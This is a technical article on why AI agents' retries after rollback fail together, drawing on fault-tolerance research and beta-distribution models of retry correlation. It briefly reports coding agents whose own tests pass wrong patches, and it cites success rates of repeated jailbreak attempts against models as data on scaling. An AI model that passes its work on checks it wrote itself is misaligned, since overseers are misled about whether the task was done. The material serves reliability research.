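# Correlated Failures on Retry After Rollback and the Limits of Resampling

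## Retrying from a saved state, and the assumption that attempts are independent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the results. When an action goes wrong, the software around the model can restore an earlier saved state and have the model try again, which is called rollback and retry. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds at a step 90% of the time would succeed 99% of the time when allowed two attempts. But a language model that restarts from the same state often repeats its mistake, which makes the second attempt much less useful.

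### A run as a chain of steps

Before each step of a run, the model reads its context, which contains the task instructions, its own earlier output and the results of earlier actions. The environment, meaning the files, running programs and outside services that the agent works on, has a separate state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a single step as a sequence in which the model samples a decision based on its context, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the software adds the decision and the observation to the context for the next step. Each step starts from the context and environment state that the previous step produced, so an early error can carry over into every later context and every later state of the files.

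A language model chooses its output partly by chance. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. At a sampling temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick others. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models on 200 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark and found 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs on identical inputs. Without such variation, a retry from an identical state in an unchanged environment would repeat the failed attempt.

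Suppose a coding agent has to fix a billing program so that it rounds invoice totals to the cent, as requested in an issue report. The agent reads the code, edits one file and runs the project's tests, and two of them fail. The software running the agent had saved a copy of the files and the conversation before the edit. It now restores both and calls the model again, and the model writes a second edit.

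The saved copy is a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the environment, the agent's context, or both, that a run can return to. Restoring it is a rollback. The second edit is a retry, which is another attempt at a step after an earlier attempt failed. The test suite is the verifier, which determines whether an attempt stands or the agent must try again. In other settings, the verifier may be a proof checker, a fixed rule, a person or a second model.

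Systems differ in what they restore on a rollback. AgentRewind saves the context and the matching environment state before each model decision. On a rollback, it reverts the files, reloads the earlier conversation from a log, and adds a short note on what the abandoned attempt revealed. Such a note is a failure record, and so is an error message that stays in the conversation. A retry is a clean restart if its context contains no trace of the failed attempt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the code, the failed attempt stays in the model's context for the retry.

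### The usual calculation

Let s be the average success rate: the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over all the states in which the agent makes attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − s)^k, and so

P(at least one of k attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) arrive at this expression in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* for a robot that may try each step of a task up to k times, when its evaluator never misjudges an outcome. The recovery probability, the chance that at least one of r retries succeeds after the first attempt fails, is therefore 1 − (1 − s)^r. At s = 0.9, a single retry fixes nine failures in ten.

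The gain looks modest for one step and becomes very large over many. If a task needs n steps in a row and each succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^n. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give the example of a purchasing agent with six steps from finding suppliers to checking delivery: at 0.9 per step it completes the purchase 53% of the time, and at 0.8 only 26%. Fifty steps at 0.9 succeed about 0.5% of the time. Allow one independent retry per step and each step now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, which gives 0.99^50, or about 60%. A completed run of this kind takes some 55 attempts on average, so the extra work is small. The same arithmetic for other values, always with fifty steps:

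| Success rate per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 88.2% | 99.4% |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used redundancy at each step to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. An error rate of 1% per move would normally end such a run after about a hundred moves. Their system gave each move to a fresh model call with minimal context and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. The system votes and does not roll back, but it benefits for the same reason as retrying from a saved state, which is that separate samples seldom make the same error. The method works only if the right move is more likely than any particular wrong one. It also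 discards replies with warning signs such as formatting mistakes, because Meyerson and colleagues suspected that errors in those replies would be correlated.

The 0.5% figure is an idealisation, since multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of dependent calls to software services, compares that product with observed results. For chains of twenty segments, the product predicts a success rate of 41.4%, but the agents succeeded in 74.4% of cases. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks when the segments form a chain. The fifty-step example is therefore a poor guide to how often a real agent would finish, but it does show what retries add when everything else stays fixed.

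### Four premises

The jump from 0.5% to 60% depends on more than the value of s. First, something has to detect the failure. The tests do this in the billing example, but an error they don't cover triggers no retry. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. An agent, tool or verifier had flagged a problem in only 29 of them (31%). This share is approximate because a language model labelled the runs and no human has yet checked a sample of the labels.

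Coding agents can also write tests that repeat the mistake in their code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines twelve programming tasks that needed only a small fix but that every agent compared had failed. The best agents' patches compiled and passed the agents' own tests, and only the benchmark's test suite showed that they were wrong. A wrong result that the verifier passes is a false accept, and allowing more retries does not remove it, because the step ends with the first result that passes. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), more retries lower the chance that the verifier rejects every attempt but do not change the error rate among accepted results.

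The rollback must also restore everything that matters to the next attempt. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for training agents, divides an agent's environment into files, the state of running programs, and the state of external systems. It requires the restored files, programs and model context to come from the same point in the run. Practical tools restore only part of this environment. AgentRewind restores the agent's working directory but cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. Claude Code reverts edits made with its file-editing tools but not changes made through shell commands. Suppose the billing agent had overwritten a configuration file with a shell command during its first attempt. The rollback would restore the old code but leave the new configuration in place, so the retry would start from a state that no checkpoint had recorded.

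Then there is the use of a single s for every attempt. A failed attempt that stays in the context can lower the chance of the next one, since the model now reads its own bad work before it acts. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the first attempt a success probability p₀ and all later ones a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts becomes

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)],

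and this reduces to the usual formula when p₁ = p₀, that is, when the failure record changes nothing. The effect could also run in the other direction. In their robot study, Wang and colleagues argue that a well-designed system finds out why an attempt failed and adapts, for instance by moving the robot or choosing another grasp, so that later attempts do better than independent ones. They accept that a system which merely runs the same policy again may do worse. Which of these happens depends on whether the diagnosis is right, and the formula has no term for that.

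Finally, one failure must not change the probability that the next attempt fails. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that errors in separate model calls with different random seeds are statistically independent. They justify this by the different seeds and sampling temperatures, and also consider what follows if the assumption is relaxed. But a seed only determines which answer is drawn from the model's probability distribution. If one wrong answer has most of the probability, ten seeds will mostly produce that answer.

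This last premise can fail even when the others hold. Suppose the tests catch the error, the rollback is perfect, and every attempt from the restored state has the same chance of success. For this particular state, that chance may still be close to zero, even though the average over all states is 0.9. In the extreme case, where every failure repeats, retries don't help, and the fifty-step chain's chance of success is again 0.5%.

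### A timeout and a misreading

The billing agent could fail in two ways. In the first, the test command needs to download a package, but the server doesn't respond in time and the command stops with an error. A minute later the server is back up and the same command works. This is a transient failure, meaning that its cause is likely to be gone by the next attempt. The formula for independent attempts describes it fairly well as long as the outage is short.

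In the second, the model takes "totals rounded to the cent" to mean that the program should round each line of the invoice before adding them up, but the tests require it to add first and round once. After the rollback, the model reads the same sentence in the same context and will probably interpret it the same way. This is a systematic failure because the cause is still present when the agent retries from the same state. Engineers drew much the same distinction for faults in ordinary software long before language-model agents existed.

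When a request times out, the server may have carried it out before the reply was lost, in which case a retry repeats the action. This is usually harmless when rerunning a test suite, but not when making a payment. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested the problem in a simulated environment where an agent had to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message. An agent that retried blindly after a timeout could send two. Agents that first checked whether the action had taken effect, and retried only if it had not, produced fewer duplicates and completed about as many tasks.

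The clearest numbers on misreadings come from repeated runs on the same task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each model ran each task five times at temperature 0.5, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, and 44% of its patches passed the tests. If every run had independently had a 44% chance of passing, all five runs would have failed on about three of the 50 tasks (0.56^5 is roughly 5.5%), but they all failed on 19.

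The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another. On a scale where identical texts score 1, GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had an average overlap of 0.27, against 0.01 for patches from different tasks. This baseline is weak, because two patches for the same bug tend to touch the same file even if the ideas behind them differ. Some of the 19 tasks may also have been too hard for GPT-5 however it interpreted the report. That distinction matters little for a system that retries, because a sixth run would probably fail either way. Llama 4 submitted five wrong patches out of five on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four. These are all older models, and current ones may well fail this way on fewer tasks.

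Rolling back does not remove a misreading that is already part of the restored state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs in their study. In 56, they judged that the fault was in a plan, a task brief or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. They based these judgements on the logs and did not rerun the agents to test them.

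A failure that retrying can't fix can look like one that it can. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried eight times to run a single test in the Django web framework. The agent kept using a form of the command that could not locate the module it needed, so the eighth attempt had no more chance of working than the first, even though a second try often clears up command errors.

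## What ordinary software showed about rollback and repeated faults

Programmers used rollback and retry to keep ordinary software running long before anyone applied them to language models. They disagreed about how often a retry would succeed, and much of the disagreement was over how much the retry differed from the first attempt.

### Soft and hard faults

A fault is a defect or bad condition, such as a bug or a full disk, and a failure is the crash or wrong result it causes. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) sorts software faults by what happens on a retry. A fault is soft if the failed operation usually succeeds when the program returns to a clean state and runs it again, and hard if the operation fails every time. Gray also calls soft faults Heisenbugs, because trying to observe one can make it disappear, and hard faults Bohrbugs, because they are solid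 like the Bohr atom. A soft fault causes a transient failure, like the billing agent's timeout, and a hard fault causes a systematic one.

Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built machines that had to keep running when a part failed. The software on these machines ran as pairs of processes. Each process checked its own data and stopped as soon as it found an error, and its partner then took over. In Gray's preferred design, the partner started without any state from the failed attempt, and the database undid whatever that attempt had left unfinished. The work then began again from the original request, which was close to a clean restart.

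Gray expected the partner to succeed because the bugs that survive testing are usually hard to reproduce. Design reviews, quality assurance, trial releases and months of production expose most of the bugs that cause a failure every time, since those are easy to find. The rest cause failures only under rare conditions, such as a brief device fault, a counter overflow, or a race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same data in an unlucky order. The timing and load differ slightly on the second run, so those conditions probably won't recur.

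The argument holds only if testing has removed the hard faults and something that matters to the failure is different the second time. Gray describes a design that does not meet the second condition. In a lockstep pair, two processors execute the same instructions at the same time. If one breaks, the other carries on, but a programming bug stops both in the same way.

His evidence was thin, as he admitted. He examined error logs from several dozen systems for the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. Whenever a spooler process failed, its partner retried the operation, and Gray counted the fault as hard if the partner failed too. One of the 132 faults was hard. He also cites a study of MVS, an IBM operating system, in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine and the routines kept the system running 76% of the time. Gray treats every fault that the system recovered from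 as soft. But a recovery routine can repair damage as well as repeat an operation, so the 76% is weaker evidence about plain retries than the spooler logs are.

Gray's own data also contained exceptions to the first premise. Customers reported 166 system failures to Tandem over seven months, and about a third came from recurring problems in new products.

### How many reported bugs a retry would survive

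Fifteen years later, Chandra and Chen tested Gray's claim on three open-source programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They started from thousands of bug reports and mailing-list messages, kept only serious faults in released versions, and removed duplicates, which left 139 bugs. They read each bug's report and eventual fix, and judged whether the program would have survived if a recovery system had restored its full state and run it again. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) built on the result the same year.

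Their classification relies on an ordinary program being deterministic when everything around it is fixed. If a rollback restores the program exactly, only a change outside the program can make the second run differ. They therefore asked whether each bug depended on the operating environment, meaning the hardware, the operating system, other programs and the timing of requests. They did not count the requests themselves, because a user who needs something done will ask for it again.

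| Program | Bugs | Independent of the environment | Dependent on a condition likely to persist | Dependent on a condition likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 139 | 113 | 14 | 12 |

A plain retry would probably fix only the faults in the last column, which make up 9% of the bugs. One version of Apache crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long address, so retrying would not have helped. A full disk is a condition outside the program, but the disk is usually still full a moment later. A slow reply from the server that looks up internet addresses is a temporary problem that a retry can fix.

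This result differs from Gray's partly because the two studies counted differently. Gray counted every failure on customers' machines, whereas Chandra and Chen counted each bug once, however many failures it caused. Users may also not report crashes they can't reproduce, which would make soft faults look rarer than they are. Chandra and Chen also reasoned from the reports without rerunning the programs. They suggest that the results differ also because developers now add features so quickly that programs never reach the stability Gray assumed.

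Much of the success of Tandem's process pairs also came from not running the same task again from the same state. In 1993, Lee and Iyer found that the pairs had recovered from 82% of the software faults in Tandem's operating system. Chandra and Chen later excluded the cases in which the backup process had started from a different state, had not repeated the task that triggered the fault, or had been the only process affected. They put the share of truly transient faults at 29%.

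### When the checkpoint saves the cause of the crash

Even a soft fault can become permanent if the recovery system saves its state at the wrong moment. Lowell and colleagues work out when this happens by examining where two requirements conflict.

They call the first one Save-work. Suppose a program flips a coin, displays "heads" and crashes. If it rolls back to a point before the flip, it may then display "tails", and the user will have seen two results that no correct run could produce together. To prevent this, the program has to save its state between the flip and the display.

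The second requirement, Lose-work, forbids saving at any point from which the crash is bound to recur. For example, a chance event, such as the order in which two messages arrive, might lead a program to clear too much memory and erase a pointer, the stored address of other data. The program crashes when it later tries to use the pointer. A checkpoint taken after the erasure contains the damaged pointer. A checkpoint taken between the chance event and the erasure contains a good pointer, but the program will erase it again after the rollback. The retry can avoid the crash only if the checkpoint was taken before the chance event, which may then turn out differently.

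Lowell and colleagues turn this into a procedure that works backwards from the crash:

- Mark every step that ends in a crash.
- Mark a step if every step that could follow it is marked.
- Also mark a step if at least one marked step could follow it and the choice depends on something that will probably be the same on a retry, such as what the user types or how full the disk is.

They call the marked steps a dangerous path. Chance events, such as scheduling decisions and message order, can turn out differently on a retry, so such an event ends the path if at least one of its outcomes avoids the crash. Recovery is possible if and only if the program never saves its state on a dangerous path. This rule holds wherever the bug is in the code. If no chance event comes before the crash, the path reaches back to the start of the program, and no checkpoint helps.

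To see how often the two requirements conflict, they planted seven kinds of error, including deleted lines of code and flipped bits in memory, in the text editor nvi and the database Postgres. Each kind caused about 50 crashes. A recovery system saved the program's state just before every output. In 37% of the crashes of nvi and 33% of those of Postgres, the system had saved the state after the planted error took effect and before the crash. The share varied a lot by type of error. For flipped bits in the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data, it was 83% in nvi and 92% in Postgres.

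The researchers then switched off the planted error after each rollback and let the program continue. It recovered only if the damage had not been saved in the checkpoint.

Lowell and colleagues combine these results with the earlier bug counts to estimate what share of application crashes a general-purpose recovery system could survive. If at most 15% of crashes come from soft faults, and at most 65% of those leave a clean checkpoint, then about 10% are recoverable. This estimate is rough because the 15% comes from Apache, GNOME and MySQL, while the 65% comes from two other programs. Lowell and colleagues call the extrapolation questionable.

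Operating-system faults did far less harm. After 350 induced system crashes for each program, nvi failed to recover in 15% of cases and Postgres in 3%, because the system usually stopped before the fault reached the program's own data. Chandra and Chen (2002), in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, compared types of recovery system and again found that recovery worked well after operating-system faults and poorly after application faults. They explain that the more often and the more completely a system saves state, the more likely it is to save something corrupted. Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs check their data for damage right before each save.

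### Changing something before the second run

If most faults are hard, a retry has to differ from the first attempt in a way that affects whether it fails. Researchers tried changing the code, the input and the environment.

Recovery blocks, which Brian Randell described in 1975, retry with different code. The program runs the main version of a block and checks the result with an acceptance test. If the test fails, the program restores the state from before the block and runs an alternative version. This can get past a hard fault if the alternative doesn't share it, but Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* cast doubt on whether separately written versions fail independently. According to *Rx* (Qin, Tucek and colleagues, 2005), software companies rarely adopted recovery blocks because writing several versions costs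 too much.

Data diversity keeps one version of the code and changes the input. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, base it on two observations. Faults often cause a failure only in special cases, and some programs can express the same input in many logically equivalent ways. For example, a program that computes the area of a polygon from a list of its corners should give the same answer whichever corner comes first. If the program crashes because the first two corners are one directly above the other, starting the list from a different corner may avoid the crash without changing the right answer. Ammann and Knight (1988), in the journal version of *Data diversity*, call the rollback form of this method a retry block. It works like a recovery block, except that the same code runs again on the re-expressed input. The method doesn't help when the input has only one form or when the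 fault affects every form.

Rx, a system by Qin and colleagues for keeping servers running, leaves the code alone and changes the environment. It works as follows.

1. During normal operation, Rx keeps snapshots of the server's memory and files, taken every 200 milliseconds in most of the experiments. A separate program, the proxy, sits between the server and its users and stores incoming requests.
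2. When the server crashes or fails one of its internal checks, Rx looks for earlier failures with similar symptoms and picks the change that worked then. If there is no match, it starts with cheap changes, such as leaving spare space around each new block of memory. Ignoring some users' requests comes last.
3. Rx restores the latest snapshot, applies the change and runs the server again, while the proxy replays the stored requests and holds back replies that users have already received.
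4. If the server fails again, Rx tries another change from the same snapshot. When it has run out of changes, it goes back to an older snapshot and starts over.
5. Once the server has run safely past the point of failure for a while, Rx removes the change. If the attempts have taken as long as a full restart would, Rx gives up and restarts the server.

Except for ignoring requests, every change Rx makes must stay within the behavior guaranteed to the server's code. For instance, Rx may allocate more memory than the server requested, but never less.

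Qin and colleagues tested Rx on six bugs in four servers, with twenty runs for each bug. The original programmers had introduced four of the bugs, and the researchers planted the other two. They also tested rollback and retry with no change to the environment.

| Server | Bug | Change that avoided the failure | Recovery with a plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid | Writes past the end of a memory block | Spare space around new blocks | Never |
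| Squid (planted) | Reads memory before setting it | New memory filled with zeros | Never |
| Squid (planted) | Uses memory after releasing it | Delayed reuse of released memory | Never |
| CVS | Releases the same memory twice | Delayed reuse of released memory | Never |
| Apache | Overflows the memory for function calls | Triggering request ignored | Never |
| MySQL | Race condition | Different scheduling | 40% of the time |

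Rx recovered from all six bugs, in between 0.017 and 0.161 seconds. Everything else was the same in the plain retries, so the comparison is good evidence that changing the environment made the difference. It is weaker evidence about bugs in general, because five of the six concern memory, which most of the available changes address. The Apache server survived only because Rx dropped the request that had crashed it, which protects the server's other users but doesn't complete the failed task. Qin and colleagues also list faults that Rx can't avoid, including memory leaks that build up over days, some logic errors, and any failure that goes undetected.

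Rx also shows that whether a fault is hard depends on what the retry keeps fixed. Chandra and Chen classified 28% of the Apache bugs as dependent on the environment. Qin and colleagues, citing the same study, put the share at around 56% because they also count the memory allocator and other system libraries as part of the environment. A buffer overflow recurs on every plain retry but may disappear if the retry lays out memory differently.

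### What carries over to language models

An ordinary program restored to the same state in the same environment will do the same thing again, but a language model may do something different on a retry because its output is sampled randomly. A model's failure can therefore be partly systematic. If the billing agent misreads the rounding instruction nine times out of ten, for example, one retry in ten will still succeed. The race condition in MySQL was also partly systematic. It depended on timing, so Gray would have called it soft, but it came back in 60% of plain retries.

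The dangerous-path rule is somewhat less useful for sampled models for the same reason. Each call could produce a different output, so hardly any path is strictly dangerous as long as the right output has some probability. But the rule only establishes that recovery is possible. If the right output has one chance in a thousand, a checkpoint just before the call is in practice not much better than one on a dangerous path.

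The lesson about damaged checkpoints applies more directly to agents. An agent that writes a wrong conclusion into its context and then saves it is much like the program that saved a wiped pointer. The next attempt starts from the saved error, and even a model that would not have made the original mistake may rely on it. The remedies also have rough counterparts. Rewording a prompt resembles re-expressing an input, although the new wording may not mean exactly the same thing.

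Gray's first premise is harder to apply to models. He could assume that years of testing had removed the faults that recur on retry and left the transient ones. There is no obvious reason to expect a model's remaining errors to be mostly transient, and GPT-5's repeated failures on the same bug reports suggest that many are not.

Random sampling doesn't make the errors independent either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had each of twelve models write several programs for each of 224 problems, then combined three or five programs by majority vote. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the improvement that would be possible if failures were independent. Voting uses repeated attempts differently from retrying, but both work less well when the attempts fail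 together. The 30% figure may overstate how alike the mistakes are, because the calculation treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, and programs with unrelated bugs can still fail the same difficult test.

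## Why attempts from the same state fail together

After a clean restart, the billing agent's second edit is a new random draw, unaffected by the first. A retry after a failure still succeeds less often than the average attempt, because states differ in difficulty and a failure is more likely to come from a hard one.

### One state and many states

The latent success rate θ is the chance that an attempt succeeds from a particular restored state. It depends on the model, its sampling settings and everything the rollback restores, and the retrying system has no access to its value. If the billing agent misreads the rounding instruction nine times in ten and nothing else can go wrong, θ is 0.1 for every clean restart, whatever happened in earlier attempts, so the attempts are independent given θ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* also assumes that once the history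 at the start of a step is fixed, attempts at that step are independent and a rejected attempt does not affect the next one.

Suppose the agent always succeeds in 80 of 100 states and succeeds half the time in the other 20, so the average success rate s is 0.9. With one first attempt per state, ten fail on average, all in the 20 hard states. Retries therefore succeed in five cases out of ten, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts nine. The rate is lower because a failure shows that the state is one of the hard ones, not because any state became harder between attempts. If θ were already known, the failure would add no information about the retry.

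Repeated runs show that success rates do differ this much between tasks. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, an Opus model failed all eight attempts on 8 of the 25 tasks and passed all eight on 6. If every task had a success rate of one half, only about one task in 256 would fall into each of these groups. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each attempted 280 chains of twenty coding requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed to complete the same 44 chains, and all ten completed the same 46. If the models had failed independently at their own average rates, the expected numbers would have been 0.2 and 0.3. The ten attempts at a chain were separate runs of separate models, so the clustering must come from the chains or from weaknesses that the models share.

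In Yang's model, the failure itself makes the state worse, whereas here the state was already bad. Success counts alone can't always distinguish these cases. If second attempts succeed much less often than first ones, the failure record may be misleading the model, or the failures may have come mostly from hard states. A clean restart removes only the first cause.

The calculations below assume clean restarts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model of repeated attempts and explicitly excludes methods that depend on earlier attempts, such as self-reflection and code repair guided by error messages.

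### The correlation between two attempts

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the results of two attempts from the same state, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Given θ, both attempts succeed with probability θ². Over all states, the chance that both succeed is E[θ²], where E means the average over states. If the attempts were independent overall, it would be s². The difference is the covariance:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[θ²] − s² = Var(θ).

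Each result on its own has variance s(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the retry correlation, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, define it for repeated answers to one question:

ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

The correlation is 0 if θ is the same in every state. It is 1 if θ is exactly 0 or 1 in every state, because that is the widest possible spread around a given average. This is the case for an ordinary program that restarts in an unchanged environment and for a language model that always picks the most likely token. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard states, Var(θ) is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04 and s(1 − s) is 0.09, so ρ is about 0.44.

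Bay and Yearick also explain why one can assume a hidden θ. By de Finetti's theorem, if the order of the attempts doesn't matter and the system could in principle keep making them forever, the results behave as if chance had picked θ once and each attempt were a separate toss of a coin with that bias. It follows that ρ can't be negative. Telling each retry to avoid the previous answer breaks the assumption that order doesn't matter.

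### The first retry succeeds with probability s(1 − ρ)

The chance of recovering on the first retry follows directly. Given θ, the first attempt fails and the second succeeds with probability (1 − θ)θ. Averaging over states gives

E[(1 − θ)θ] = s − E[θ²] = s − s² − Var(θ) = s(1 − s)(1 − ρ).

The first attempt fails with probability 1 − s. Dividing by this gives

P(retry succeeds, given that the first attempt failed) = s(1 − ρ).

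The proof uses only the mean and variance of θ, so the result holds for any distribution of θ. For the 100 states above, it gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.5, which matches the count of five recoveries in ten.

By the same reasoning, an attempt after a success succeeds with probability s + ρ(1 − s). At s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the next attempt succeeds 95% of the time after a success and 45% of the time after a failure. A failure changes the forecast much more than a success does because failures are rarer.

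### The fifty-step chain with correlated retries

At s = 0.9, the fifty-step chain finished about 60% of the time with one independent retry per step. If ρ = 0.5 and θ is drawn separately for each step, the retry succeeds 45% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945, and the chain finishes with probability 0.945^50, or about 6%.

| Retry correlation ρ | Chance that the retry succeeds | Chance that the chain finishes |
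|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60.5% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 22.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the chain's chance of finishing by more than a third. At ρ = 0.5, the average success rate per attempt would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.98 to bring that chance back to 60%.

Drawing θ separately for each step is a simplification. If a misread task makes every step of a run harder, failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more of the other runs finish. The results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* give some support to separate draws. If certain chains were hard throughout, they would tend to fail early, and the failure rate among the remaining chains would drop. But a constant failure rate per request predicted the share of chains with no errors after twenty requests to within three percentage points for all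 ten models. Later requests may be harder, though, which could hide such a drop.

### Later retries and the beta distribution

The first retry's chance of success depends only on s and ρ, but the chances for later retries depend on the whole distribution of θ. Under the hidden-θ model, the chance that n attempts all fail is E[(1 − θ)^n]. This is at least (1 − s)^n, the usual formula for independent attempts, because a few very hard states raise the average more than easy states lower it.

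Calculating actual numbers requires choosing a distribution for θ. The most common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1), its average is s = α/(α + β), and its retry correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). Setting s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5 gives α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Under this distribution, written Beta(0.9, 0.1), θ is above 0.99 in about 62% of states, below 0.5 in 8%, and below 0.1 in 1.4%. So the agent nearly always succeeds in most states and does badly in a few.

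For a beta distribution, the chance that all n attempts fail is B(α, β + n)/B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function. It can also be written as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails after all earlier ones have failed. For Beta(0.9, 0.1), the product starts 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7, and the factors approach 1. After n failures in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n), which here is 0.9/(1 + n). A retrying system can use this falling probability to decide when to stop.

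| Attempts so far | Chance that all have failed, if independent | Chance that all have failed, Beta(0.9, 0.1) | Chance that the next succeeds if they have, Beta(0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^10 | 1.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^100 | 0.17% | 0.9% |

Ten attempts all fail about 1.3% of the time, compared with one time in ten billion if they were independent. In the fifty-step chain, the chance of finishing with two retries per step is 14%, compared with 95% if attempts were independent. Nine retries per step raise it only to 52%, which is lower than the chance with one independent retry per step.

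Kazdan and colleagues tested how well the beta distribution fits by using it to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for values of k too large to measure directly with few attempts. They fitted its two parameters to the number of successes on each problem, using 10,000 attempts in total across a dataset, and compared the predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The fit predicted pass@k considerably better than earlier methods, including one that extends a straight line through the measured values on a logarithmic plot. This supports using the beta distribution for questions that a model answers in one go, but an agent's states mid-task may follow a different distribution.

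### Why average misses fall as a power law

In any single state with θ above zero, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Averaged over many states, the miss rate often falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true.

After k attempts, the states with θ well above 1/k have almost all produced a success, while most of those well below 1/k have not. The average miss rate is therefore roughly the share of states with θ below 1/k. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1/k, and the exact miss rate is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts from the same state then all fail 9% of the time, while ten independent attempts with the same average success rate of one half would all fail only 0.1% of the time. As k grows, the remaining misses come from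 increasingly hard states.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that for small θ the density of states is close to Cθ^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k

average miss rate ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers other than whole ones. This is a power law with exponent b. They also prove the converse: if the average miss rate follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form, as long as it is reasonably smooth there and no share of the problems has a θ of exactly zero. For a beta distribution the exponent is α. Halving the misses then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is a factor of about 2.2 for Beta(0.9, 0.1).

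The researchers checked the explanation on existing records of repeated attempts. One set had Pythia models solving 128 competition mathematics problems. The other had attacks on several well-known models with 159 harmful prompts, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. For each problem or prompt, the miss rate fell exponentially as attempts increased. In most cases, the average miss rate across problems or prompts fell as a power law, and individual success rates clustered near zero, as predicted. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average miss rate fell faster than any power law. The attacks on it had succeeded on every prompt within the attempt budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

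In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) reached a power law from a similar starting point. He imagined a model that has memorized every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. The probability of failure varies between questions according to a beta distribution. Because he applied the distribution to failures, his exponent β corresponds to α here. Fitting the curve to several models' results on mathematics and coding tasks gave exponents of around 0.35. At that rate, halving the misses takes about seven times as many attempts.

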